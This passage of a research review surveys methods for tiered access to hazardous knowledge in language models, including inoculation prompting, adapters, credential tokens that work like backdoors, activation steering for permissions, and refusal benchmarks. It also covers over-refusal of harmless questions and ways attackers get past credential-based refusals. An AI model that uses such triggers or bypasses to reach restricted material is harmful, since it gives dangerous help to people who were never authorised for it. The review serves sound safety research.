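The legitimate-purpose control suggests a more general method. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour, so that the behaviour no longer looks like the assistant's own choice. The developer then trains the model as usual and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues published this method separately in 2025, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*.

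Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. On unrelated prompts, the model then replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They then repeated the training, but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples only. When prompted without that instruction, the new model reliably replied in French.

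Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish answers unsurprising, which leaves less for training to change in the model's default behaviour. The instruction has to describe the behaviour for this to work. When they tried to prevent emergent misalignment from insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar one that did not mention them failed. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training generally suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested.

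Teaching a model that a behaviour is acceptable may not be enough to prevent emergent misalignment when it learns that behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used synthetic documents to convince a model that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, was compatible with being aligned, but this did not prevent emergent misalignment. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about as well as models that had never learned to hack. This suggests that the training requests for a tier should themselves include the legitimate purpose, and that a general policy statement would be a weak substitute.

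Schreiber and Goldstein report that inoculation cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to about 3%. For inoculation, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues mainly used an instruction telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, possibly because it described malice in general rather than the code. Tiered access would fail if this happened, because the risky behaviour must disappear when the user has no authorisation.

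Inoculation can also make the suppressed behaviour easy to bring back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with many harmless ones. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same format as the training data. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but almost always did with it.

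Similar instructions also triggered the persona. "When roleplaying, be funny!" triggered it up to 90% of the time in some of the nine models and never in others. Even telling the model never to adopt an unexpected character could trigger it. A different inoculation instruction leaked much less, so a provider would have to test the exact wording it plans to use.

An ordinary sentence is a poor credential because an unauthorised user could type something close enough to it. Token Inoculation reduces this risk by using a special token that only the provider's software can insert. Inoculation may have side effects even without leakage. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it made the model more likely to follow explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour. One of the two, Qwen 2.5 7B, also complied more with harmful requests in general. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding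 refusals of harmful requests to the training data.

### Direct tests of spillover between categories

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to comply in one harm category will also comply in others. They trained Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B to stop refusing either cybersecurity requests or requests in a category they called safety, then measured refusals in seven categories. One method was fine-tuning on compliant answers from other models. The other, refusal unlearning, lowered the probability of the model's own refusals, which requires no harmful answers.

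The table gives the share of requests refused before and after fine-tuning, with Mistral's figure first and Qwen's second. For the last column, the researchers added some ordinary instructions and refusals from the other categories to the training data.

| Test category | Before training | Trained to comply on cybersecurity | Trained to comply on safety | Trained on safety, with refusals elsewhere |
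|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67%, 93% | 8%, 13% | 17%, 5% | 99%, 75% |
| Safety | 94%, 98% | 75%, 83% | 26%, 13% | 28%, 16% |
| Toxicity | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 93%, 62% | 98%, 85% |
| Bias | 97%, 100% | 91%, 94% | 45%, 35% | 96%, 85% |
| Privacy | 28%, 32% | 26%, 32% | 17%, 12% | 43%, 36% |
| Medical and legal | 46%, 42% | 39%, 42% | 30%, 22% | 53%, 45% |
| Sensitive content | 23%, 35% | 23%, 33% | 9%, 18% | 23%, 25% |

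Training on cybersecurity mostly affected cybersecurity. The main spillover was into the safety category, where refusals fell by 19 percentage points in Mistral and 15 in Qwen. Refusal unlearning had a similar effect, with safety refusals falling by 30 points in Mistral and 7 in Qwen.

Training on the safety category, by contrast, weakened refusals in every category. Qwen refused fewer cybersecurity requests after this training than it did after training on cybersecurity itself. The safety prompts came from several general collections of harmful prompts, and their breadth may partly explain the wider effect. A provider that trains a permissive model should probably define the permitted subject narrowly.

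When the training data included refusals from the other categories, Mistral's refusals in those categories returned to about their original level or rose above it, while it still complied with most safety requests. Qwen's refusals recovered only partly. Adding refusals to the unlearning method worked less well and left Mistral's refusals in the bias category at 57%.

Mushtaq and colleagues also compared how Mistral represented the categories before this training. In an early layer, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations for safety requests, while the safety direction overlapped with every other category. The spillover from training followed the same pattern. This supports the idea that shared representations make selective training harder, although two trained categories are too few to establish it.

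Some of the lost refusals may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from learning to comply. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that even harmless specialist training can erode refusals. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on cybersecurity data became more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text the model reads contains hidden instructions, and more likely to disclose sensitive information. Mushtaq and colleagues compared their models only with the originals. Comparing them with a copy trained on harmless security questions would have shown how much of the 15 to 19 points came from fine-tuning of any sort.

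### Adapters for authorised users

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *Palette* specifically for authorised users. For each permitted subject, they train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a provider can attach to a model or remove. The adapter stays on the provider's servers, and the software loads it only for users with the right clearance.

The method starts from a refusal direction r, found by subtracting averages as in the original refusal experiments. The researchers choose the direction whose removal does most to unlock the permitted requests and least to unlock the others or change ordinary answers. They then train the adapter in one block of the model to turn the activations h into

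h − yλr

where λ is the strength of the change, and y is 1 for permitted requests and 0 for all other requests. The adapter thus learns to remove the refusal signal when the subject is permitted and to leave the activations alone otherwise. This is much like the exception rule in the worked example with two categories, except that here a real model learns it from training.

Tan, Song and colleagues tested the adapters on Llama 3.1 8B with expert-level questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and with a general set of harmful requests. The table shows the share that the model refused.

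| Permitted subject | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| Chemistry | 7% | 75% | 99% | 98% |
| Biology | 88% | 10% | 98% | 95% |
| Cybersecurity | 94% | 85% | 3% | 85% |

Each adapter removed almost all refusals in its own subject and left most of the others in place. But the chemistry adapter let through a quarter of the biology questions, and the cybersecurity adapter raised the share of general harmful requests that the model did not refuse from under 1% to 15%. A company would be unlikely to accept failure rates that high in subjects its users had no clearance for.

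Conditional steering leaked much more on the same model. When it permitted cybersecurity, refusals of biology questions fell to 12%.

The researchers also checked whether the answers were correct, since a model can stop refusing and still answer incorrectly. The adapters answered an average of 54% of questions correctly across the three permitted subjects, compared with 45% for conditional steering. On subjects that were off limits, the adapters answered 7% correctly, compared with 41% for conditional steering.

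The selectivity depended on which refusals were in the training data. When the data included no refusals for a category unrelated to the permitted one, the model usually still refused requests in that category, but compliance spread to closely related categories that were left out. For example, a model trained to permit hate speech without any examples of refusing disinformation became worse at refusing disinformation. To find such borderline cases, the method trains the model briefly on random examples, then adds the forbidden requests whose refusals weakened most.

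A smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B tested distinctions within a category. One profile let a game developer get dialogue with mild verbal violence but not graphic violence. With the adapter, the model answered 88% of permitted requests, up from 46%, and refused 96% of forbidden ones, down from 98%. As in the political experiments, the text of a request was enough to show whether it was permitted. The cybersecurity adapter, by contrast, made the model comply with requests across the whole subject.

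No published experiment seems to train a frontier model to comply in one harm category and then measure its refusals in the others. The closest is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), in which the company rewarded its open-weight model gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts in general. Refusals fell to nearly zero with little loss of ability. Because the training wasn't limited to one category, the result doesn't show how far compliance would spread from one category to others.

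## Experiments that tie permission to a credential

An adapter gives authorised users slightly different weights. Several research groups have instead kept the same weights for everyone and made the model's response depend on a signal from the provider. This is possible because a model computes each next word from all the text in front of it, including anything the provider's software adds. If the training examples pair a question with an answer when a certain token is present, and with a refusal when it is absent, the model can learn to answer only when it sees the token. Security researchers call this mechanism a backdoor when an attacker plants it, but a provider can use it legitimately to tie permission to a credential.

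The exception rule in the two-category worked example depended on such a credential. Token Inoculation is the most detailed test so far of whether training can make a model follow that kind of rule on hazardous subjects.

### How Token Inoculation trains the model

Lee and colleagues adapted inoculation prompting by replacing the written instruction with a new, initially meaningless token. They trained the model in two stages.

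The first stage was continued pre-training, in which a model does more of the next-word prediction it did in its initial training. The researchers used 5,000 biology documents that come with the WMDP benchmark and 10,000 general documents. They put the token in front of each biology sentence that scored as hazardous.

To score the sentences, the researchers collected some containing words about manipulating organisms, such as "plasmid", "CRISPR" or "gain-of-function", and others containing clinical words, such as "patient", "mortality" or "symptom". They converted each sentence to a vector representing its meaning, averaged the vectors in each group and subtracted one average from the other. A sentence's hazard score is the cosine similarity between its vector and that difference. About 40% of the biology sentences scored above their threshold of 0.15.

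This is a crude measure of hazard, since most of the first word list is ordinary laboratory vocabulary. In one document, the token came before a textbook immunology statement that natural killer cells and T cells control cells infected with Epstein-Barr virus.

The second stage was fine-tuning on three kinds of example:

- 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material, each followed by the token and then the answer
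- 500 of the same questions without the token, each followed by a refusal
- about 7,000 harmless conversations and questions

Since 500 questions appear in both forms, the model has to use the token, and not just the wording, to decide whether to answer them.

Both stages contribute to the drop in accuracy on hazardous questions. In Qwen 2.5 14B, fine-tuning without any marked sentences reduced accuracy to 36.9%, while the full method reduced it to 17.9%. The threshold for marking sentences also affects how broadly the model refuses. Marking 86% of the sentences made the model worse at harmless virology, and marking only 25% left more hazardous knowledge available to the public. A provider that wanted to change the threshold would have to mark the text again and retrain the model.

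### Refusals for users without the token

The main results come from multiple-choice questions asked without the token, as a member of the public would ask them. The table gives averages over three training runs of Qwen 2.5 14B. The harmless subjects are general biology, virology and subjects outside science and technology. RMU is an unlearning method that edits a model's weights to remove hazardous knowledge.

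| Training | Accuracy on hazardous biology | Accuracy on harmless subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Refusals count as wrong answers, so accuracy can fall below the 25% that guessing would give. Ordinary refusal training used the same refusals and harmless examples but no hazardous answers. It suppressed the hazardous material most thoroughly, but it also made the model much less useful because the model began refusing harmless questions. In one comparison on 166 harmless virology questions, the model with ordinary refusal training refused 97 and the model with Token Inoculation refused 33.

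Those 33 are still a fifth of the questions. The advantage also varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B kept more of the hazardous knowledge (30.2% accuracy) and lost more of the harmless knowledge, where accuracy fell from 71.9% to 56.2%. In Phi-4, which also has 14 billion weights, Token Inoculation scored 0.79 on the paper's combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 0.76 for ordinary refusal training. The three runs of ordinary refusal training on Qwen 14B also differed widely, so their average is a rather unstable benchmark.

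A multiple-choice letter conveys little, so Lee and colleagues also removed the options and had the model write its own answers. Three language models checked each answer to a hazardous question for actionable detail, such as quantities, conditions or procedures, and an answer counted as actionable if any of them found some.

| Training | Hazardous questions refused | Hazardous questions answered with actionable detail | Virology questions refused | Virology questions answered correctly |
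|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5% | 45.0% | 0% | 34.3% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 94.7% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 13.8% | 0% | 24.7% |

The model was less selective here, refusing nearly nine in ten hazardous questions but also three in ten harmless questions about virology. Correct answers on virology fell by only about five percentage points, so the original model would probably have got most of the refused questions wrong. Those refusals would still make the model hard for a virologist to use.

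RMU almost never refused, and 91% of its answers to hazardous questions were wrong, but a wrong answer can still contain dangerous detail. On the 142 questions whose correct answers at least two judges considered actionable, 38.7% of RMU's answers contained such detail, compared with 8.5% for Token Inoculation and 2.8% for ordinary refusal training.

These results are the best available evidence that training can make a model partly selective within biology. They concern the public, so they don't show whether the model is selective for a user who has the credential.

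### Does knowing the answer make refusal more precise?

Lee and colleagues argue that their model's refusals are more precise because it has learned the answers it must withhold. To learn to produce a hazardous answer, the model has to represent what the user is asking for, and its refusals can then depend on that representation. A model that has learned only to refuse may rely on vocabulary, which hazardous and harmless biology share.

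To test this, they varied how much the model learned. They started several runs from the same checkpoint and changed the share of hazardous training questions that came with the correct answer, from 30% to 100% in five steps. The refusals, harmless examples and training settings stayed the same. They then measured how selective each model's refusals were:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions) / (refusal rate on hazardous questions)

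A model that refuses both kinds of question equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. Based on the open-ended refusal rates in the table, Token Inoculation would score 0.66 and ordinary refusal training would score 0.49.

Across 24 runs, the models that answered hazardous questions more accurately with the token also tended to be more selective without it (rank correlation 0.54). In a smaller experiment with answers of several sentences, the correlation was 0.68.

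The evidence is suggestive, with two qualifications. The researchers randomised the share of correct answers, but the 0.54 is the correlation between selectivity and the accuracy each model ended up with, which they did not directly control. In the smaller experiment, they also reported a correlation of 0.52 between selectivity and the assigned share. Wrong answers may also do more than withhold knowledge. For instance, they could teach the model to give unreliable answers when the token is present, which might weaken the contrast between the two conditions.

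The result fits the pruning experiments, in which Llama classified far more harmless requests as harmful after pruning removed the weights behind harmful answers. If the explanation is right, a provider that removes hazardous knowledge from its public model may make that model's refusals less precise.

### What happens when the token is present

The researchers tested how the models behave when the provider's software inserts the token at the start of the reply, but they did not run a tier in which verified users receive it. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 14B on multiple-choice questions, after training in the ordinary chat format.

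| Condition | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Hazardous questions refused | Virology questions refused | General biology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Provider inserts the token | 80.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No token | 10.1% | 86.3% | 25.3% | 20.4% |
| User types the token | 8.2% | 88.8% | 38.0% | 32.1% |

With the token, the model recovered all of its accuracy on hazardous questions and refused none. Llama and Phi-4 came within three percentage points of their original accuracy. A user who typed the token into a question gained nothing, probably because the model had learned to respond to it only at the start of a reply. Typing it made Llama refuse almost everything, including 99% of questions on subjects outside science and technology.

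The effect of the token also survived further safety training. Lee and colleagues trained the open-ended model to refuse jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get past refusals. Without the token, the model then answered only 1.3% of hazardous questions correctly. With it, the model answered 43.6% correctly, about as many as the original. A provider could therefore strengthen the public refusals without taking help away from verified users, at least on these questions.

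So one set of weights can refuse to answer hazardous biology questions for most users and answer them for others. As a tier, though, this is very coarse, because the model refuses credentialed users nothing in the hazardous set. A vaccine researcher would get every biology answer the benchmark covers, whether or not they needed it for their research. The WMDP questions are also fairly mild stand-ins for dangerous requests, because the benchmark's makers removed operationally sensitive information before publishing it.

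The researchers did not test whether the token affects other harm categories, but their results suggest it might. In a late layer of the model, the token made "virus" more likely, as intended, but it also made "Sorry" and "Cannot" much less likely. In a model that had skipped the marking stage, the token still suppressed "Cannot" but no longer favoured words about viruses. Part of its effect may therefore be a general suppression of refusal, with the marked text steering it towards biology. If so, the model might also be more likely to help a verified biologist with malware or fraud. Measuring refusals in those categories with the token present would show whether it is.

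### The same method in cybersecurity

Lee and colleagues repeated the training for cybersecurity and report a better balance of safety and usefulness than the other methods at comparable levels of hazardous knowledge. They had to add almost 3,000 questions about defensive and other harmless security topics to the training data. They explain that harmless security knowledge lies closer to the hazardous kind, so the model would otherwise refuse too much.

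The hazard score for this experiment separated practical sentences from conceptual or defensive ones. The words that marked a sentence as practical included "exploit" and "backdoor", but also the names of the network tools nmap and Wireshark and of common C functions. The score therefore distinguishes hands-on work from discussion, but not attack from defence. That might suit a tier for penetration testers, who need the hands-on material, but the token would release all of it, so an attacker who obtained access would receive the same help.

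### Secret keys and permission labels

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already trained a credential into Llama models in *SudoLM*. The credential was a key of ten random tokens that authorised users put in the system prompt. They trained the models to prefer a detailed answer to a restricted question when the key was present and a refusal when it was not. One experiment restricted all medical questions, and the other restricted facts about a chosen group of fictitious authors.

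In the medical experiment, the models chose correctly between answering and refusing at least 99.7% of the time. Since 40% of the test questions called for a refusal, the models answered fewer than 1% of unauthorised questions. In the experiment with fictitious authors, accuracy was 94.8% to 98.1%, but only about one test question in eleven called for a refusal. The published precision and recall imply that unauthorised users got an answer about 17% of the time from Llama 2 7B, 11% from Llama 3 8B and 1% from Llama 2 13B.

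Liu and colleagues also tried guessing the key with random strings of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, ten of each length, and the models refused every time. They conclude that only an exact match works. But random guesses share almost nothing with the real key, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker has nine of the ten tokens right.

The key gives only two levels of access, one with the key and one without. A provider with separate tiers for biology and cybersecurity needs the model to check that the user's permission matches the subject of the question. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *Chain-of-Authorization*. The provider's software puts the user's permissions into the system prompt as plain text. The model writes down the subject of the question, what the user has permission for, and whether the two match, then answers or refuses.

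The training examples covered users with the right permission, users with permission for something else, and members of the public with none. One of the five test datasets was WMDP, with biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as the permissions. The table shows how often each model answered a WMDP question for a user who should not have received an answer. The researchers also retrained SudoLM on the same data for comparison.

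| Model | Chain-of-Authorization, wrong permission | Chain-of-Authorization, no permission | SudoLM, wrong permission | SudoLM, no permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.1% | 6.5% | 100% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.1% | 0% | 78.6% | 9.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 98.5% | 17.8% |

With SudoLM's training, a user approved for chemistry could usually get answers about biology. The models seem to have learned to respond to the presence of a permission, regardless of what it covered. The retest put SudoLM at a disadvantage because it used permission labels, whereas Liu and colleagues had designed SudoLM for a single secret key. The retrained models also scored only 24% to 35% on WMDP for users with the right permission, close to guessing, so the training may have gone badly in general. But a company with several tiers would still need to test for this failure, and it would miss it by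 testing only approved users and the public.

Chain-of-Authorization largely avoided the problem. When the researchers rewrote requests to be more persuasive or to cite an authority, users with the wrong permission still got answers at most 0.3% of the time. For users with the right permission, accuracy on WMDP stayed within about two percentage points of that of a model trained without any access control. On MMLU, which the researchers divided into 57 separate permissions, accuracy was 3 to 10 points lower.

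The models' activations help explain why the written check matters. Li and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions. The activations for matching and mismatched permissions still overlapped at the end of the prompt, but they formed separate groups after the model had written its check. When the researchers inserted a false mismatch into the check, refusals rose from 0% to 100%, so the final response depended on what the check contained. An attacker would instead want to insert a false match, to turn a refusal into an answer.

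This is good evidence that even quite small models can learn that permission for one hazardous subject does not cover another. It is weaker evidence that they can distinguish between requests within a subject, because a biology permission applied to every biology question in WMDP, and the model only had to identify the subject. The experiment also did not test harms that no permission covered, such as fraud or hate speech.

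### Permission applied to the activations

Two related methods get the user's permission from the provider's system, so the credential does not have to appear in the text. They then adjust the model's activations to match that permission, without changing its weights. Both build on the finding that activations for the same question differ systematically when the prompt describes different permissions.

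Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, averaged the activations for each permission to get a reference point, or anchor. When a user asks something, the system measures how far the activations h are from the user's own anchor. It does nothing if they are close and refuses if they are very far away. In between, it moves them towards the user's anchor and slightly away from the others:

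h′ = h + α(c_user − h) − β Σ(c_other − h)

Here c_user is the anchor for the user's permission, and the sum covers the permissions the user lacks. The constants α = 0.6 and β = 0.02 set the strength of the pull and the push, respectively.

The test data were 11,000 synthetic questions about a company with five departments, including finance and legal, each entitled to different information. With the method, restricted terms appeared in the answers at a rate of 0.5% to 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the system prompt only stated the rules. When users pretended to have another role, 8% to 10% of attempts got past the method, compared with roughly 30% for the written rules.

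Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, trained the change to the activations instead of computing it from averages. They found that much of the difference between permissions lies along very few directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 13 of the 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of it. Their method therefore learns a small set of directions R and alters the activations only along them:

h′ = h + αRᵀ(ψ(Rh) − Rh)

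The function ψ is a small learned adjustment, different for each permission, and α again sets the strength.

The experiment used records from a medical administration system, with four roles and four levels of access for each. The prompt contained the full record, and the model had to reveal only the fields that the user was allowed to see. Without any rules, it leaked restricted information about 97% of the time. The better of two versions of PERMIT reduced this to 0% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Qwen, compared with 9.0% and 42.2% for rules in the system prompt. In Llama, leakage rose to 1.0% when prompts told the model to act as though the user were an administrator.

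Neither method was tested on dangerous knowledge. Withholding a patient's telephone number differs from withholding the method for making a pathogen more harmful, because the number is easy to identify and the rest of the answer does not depend on it. Hazardous and harmless biology overlap far more. Both methods also require something outside the model to establish who the user is beforehand, and Sun and colleagues give no formal guarantee of security.

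The next table puts the methods side by side. The last column mixes different measures, so it cannot rank them.

| Method | Signal of permission | Subjects tested | How often the wrong user got restricted material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Inoculation (Lee and colleagues) | Token that the provider inserts before the reply | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 10.1% of hazardous biology questions answered correctly; actionable detail in 6.9% of open-ended answers |
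| SudoLM (Liu and colleagues) | Ten random tokens in the system prompt | Medicine, fictitious authors | Under 1% for medicine; about 1% to 17% for authors |
| Chain-of-Authorization (Li and colleagues) | Labels in the system prompt and a written check | Hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, plus four other datasets | On hazardous subjects, 0% to 0.1% with the wrong permission and 0% to 6.5% with none |
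| Anchors (Zhang and colleagues) | Permission that selects a reference point in the activations | Synthetic company departments | Restricted terms at a rate of 0.5% to 0.9%; 8% to 10% of impersonation attempts |
| PERMIT (Sun and colleagues) | Permission that selects a learned change to the activations | Medical administration records | 0% and 2.5% |

### Why the provider has to control the credential

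In all of these methods, something outside the model establishes who the user is, and the model or its software then acts on the result. A model cannot establish a user's identity from a conversation. In tests reported in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026), three of five models first rejected a user's claim to be their developer, then wrote a quiz for the user, marked the answers and accepted the claim.

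Who holds the credential also matters. SudoLM's authorised users have the key, so any of them can pass it on, and Liu and colleagues warn that a leak would open the restricted knowledge to others. Because training builds one fixed key into the model, replacing a leaked key would mean retraining it. With Token Inoculation, the provider's software could check the account and insert the token without showing it to the user, so the provider could cut off a single account without changing the model. People can still share accounts, though. *BioTIER: A Refusal Benchmark for Targeted Biological Risk Mitigation* (2026) recommends verified access but lists credential sharing and the difficulty of verifying intent among the obstacles.

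Releasing the model's weights removes all of this protection. Someone who runs the model on their own computer controls the system prompt, the start of the reply and the activations, and can insert the token or skip the permission check. They may also be able to recover a secret key, since *Locket* (2025) notes that an attacker can extract passwords from model weights and share them. They can also fine-tune the model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues in which a few examples were enough to recover abilities locked behind a password. Lee and colleagues therefore limit their claims to models that users reach through a provider's service.

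El Feghali and colleagues propose a credential that might still control access after a model's weights are published. The credential is a key that specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the weights. The model has only its public abilities in the published arrangement, and applying the key exposes the restricted ones. The developer has to train both arrangements from the start, because shuffling the weights of a finished model would destroy it.

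In one test, a model with 180 million weights memorised 400 invented biographies that only the key could unlock. An attacker who fine-tuned the public version on half of them recovered none of the other half, and an attacker with up to 90% of the key recovered almost nothing. But the largest model tested had only 650 million weights, and the restricted abilities were harmless stand-ins, such as Spanish. The researchers offer no proof of security, and they found that the rearranged weights leave a partly detectable trace. A key leak could not be undone, because the developer could not recall copies already downloaded.

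A provider that keeps its weights private could run different parts of the model depending on a user's credential. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train a model with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Training directs what the model learns about each subject into that subject's module. Removing the module leaves a model close to one that never saw the material, so an unauthorised user has no hidden knowledge to unlock with a prompt. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the method closely matched the effect of filtering the subject out of the training data.

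That would avoid relying on refusals to protect the restricted subjects, but it shares the token's weakness within a subject, because a user with the cybersecurity module has all of it. Two Anthropic researchers worked on the method, but the company has not applied it to any Claude model or tested it at the scale of the most capable models. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do real tasks. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

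## Tests of released models on graded dual-use questions

The researchers who tied permission to a credential trained their own small models. A commercial tier would give verified users access to much larger models, which outsiders usually cannot retrain or inspect for activations. Outsiders can still send a released model questions of increasing risk and record which ones it refuses. If the model refuses to help someone weaponise a virus but answers routine questions about the same virus, the service can distinguish between some biology requests, whether through the model itself or a safety classifier around it.

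### Biology questions sorted by who should get an answer

*BioTIER* is the published test that comes closest to the design of a verified-user tier. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand and sorted them into three sets. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a different level of access for each set.

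| Set | Prompts | Examples of subjects | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Obtaining live dangerous pathogens, getting past the screening of DNA orders | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Detailed methods for engineering viruses or measuring amounts of a pathogen | Verified researchers |
| Related biology | 144 | Ordinary laboratory techniques, general facts about virology and bioweapons | Everyone |

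The researchers sent every prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers, mostly through the companies' APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model. They counted a refusal whenever the API reported a block. Three language models classified the other responses, counting any substantive response as an answer even if it included warnings.

The table shows a selection of the results. The middle column combines the two sets that a model should refuse for the public.

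| Model | Risky prompts refused (398) | Harmless prompts answered (144) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 94.9% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20, May 2026 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | 98–100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.1% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May 2026 | 45.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and three Mistral models answered nearly everything, though the Mistral models refused about 10% of the risky prompts. Anthropic's strictest models refused nearly all the risky prompts but also up to a quarter of the harmless ones, mostly on subjects close to the boundary. GPT-5 refused fewer risky prompts and almost no harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap between its two refusal rates of the models in the table, more than 80 percentage points. Whether that makes it better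 than GPT-5 depends on how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a wrong answer.

The main results combine the two risky sets, so they do not directly show whether a model treats them differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the strictest models, answered 3.6% of the 398 risky prompts, or about 14. Even if all 14 came from the dual-use set, the model refused at least 90% of that set. A tier for verified researchers would have to reverse nearly all of those refusals while keeping the ones in the catastrophe set.

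GPT-5's score is much less informative, because it is consistent with refusal patterns that would need opposite corrections. The model could have refused every catastrophe prompt and 29% of the dual-use ones, or every dual-use prompt and only 57% of the catastrophe ones.

In the catastrophe set, one theme, which the researchers keep anonymous for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the risky prompts that even the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. A provider that relied on these refusals to protect the most dangerous material would already be exposing some of it to the public.

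No open-weight model in the original test refused half of the risky prompts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives a higher refusal rate, 64.6%, for Beam, a newer open-weight model that ranked second among the 13 compared. Reflection AI also reports that in its own tests across many harm categories, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

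### The same task with a more dangerous target

The prompts in *BioTIER* differ in subject, length and style as well as risk. The harmless ones are generally shorter and more conceptual, so a model could tell them from the riskier ones partly by how practical a question sounds. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using 47 groups of three prompts in which the protein-design task stays much the same but the target changes.

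In one group, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The benign target is the human protein EGFR, the borderline target comes from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and the dual-use target is a staphylococcal toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. In general, targets count as borderline if they come from organisms that require the second-highest level of laboratory containment or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens. Dual-use targets are toxins or come from organisms under the strictest controls.

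The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that every model should refuse. These use dangerous targets from the same pool as the dual-use prompts, but they explicitly ask for help making something more harmful and give no defensive or medical purpose. In May 2026, the researchers ran all the prompts five times on 19 models. The table gives the refusal rates for nine of the models.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Explicitly harmful | J |
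|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 |
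| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 89.3% | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.00 |

The last column is Youden's J, a measure of how well a model separates dual-use prompts from benign ones:

J = (refusal rate on dual-use prompts) − (refusal rate on benign prompts)

A model that refuses both kinds of prompt at the same rate has a J of 0, and one that refuses only the dual-use prompts has a J of 1. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models, but its J was close to zero because it refused almost everything. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

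Overall refusal rates can be misleading even when comparing versions within one model family. All three Claude Opus versions refused every dual-use prompt outright, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, and refusals of benign prompts more than doubled. The increase did not reduce dual-use answers, because Opus 4.6 already gave none.

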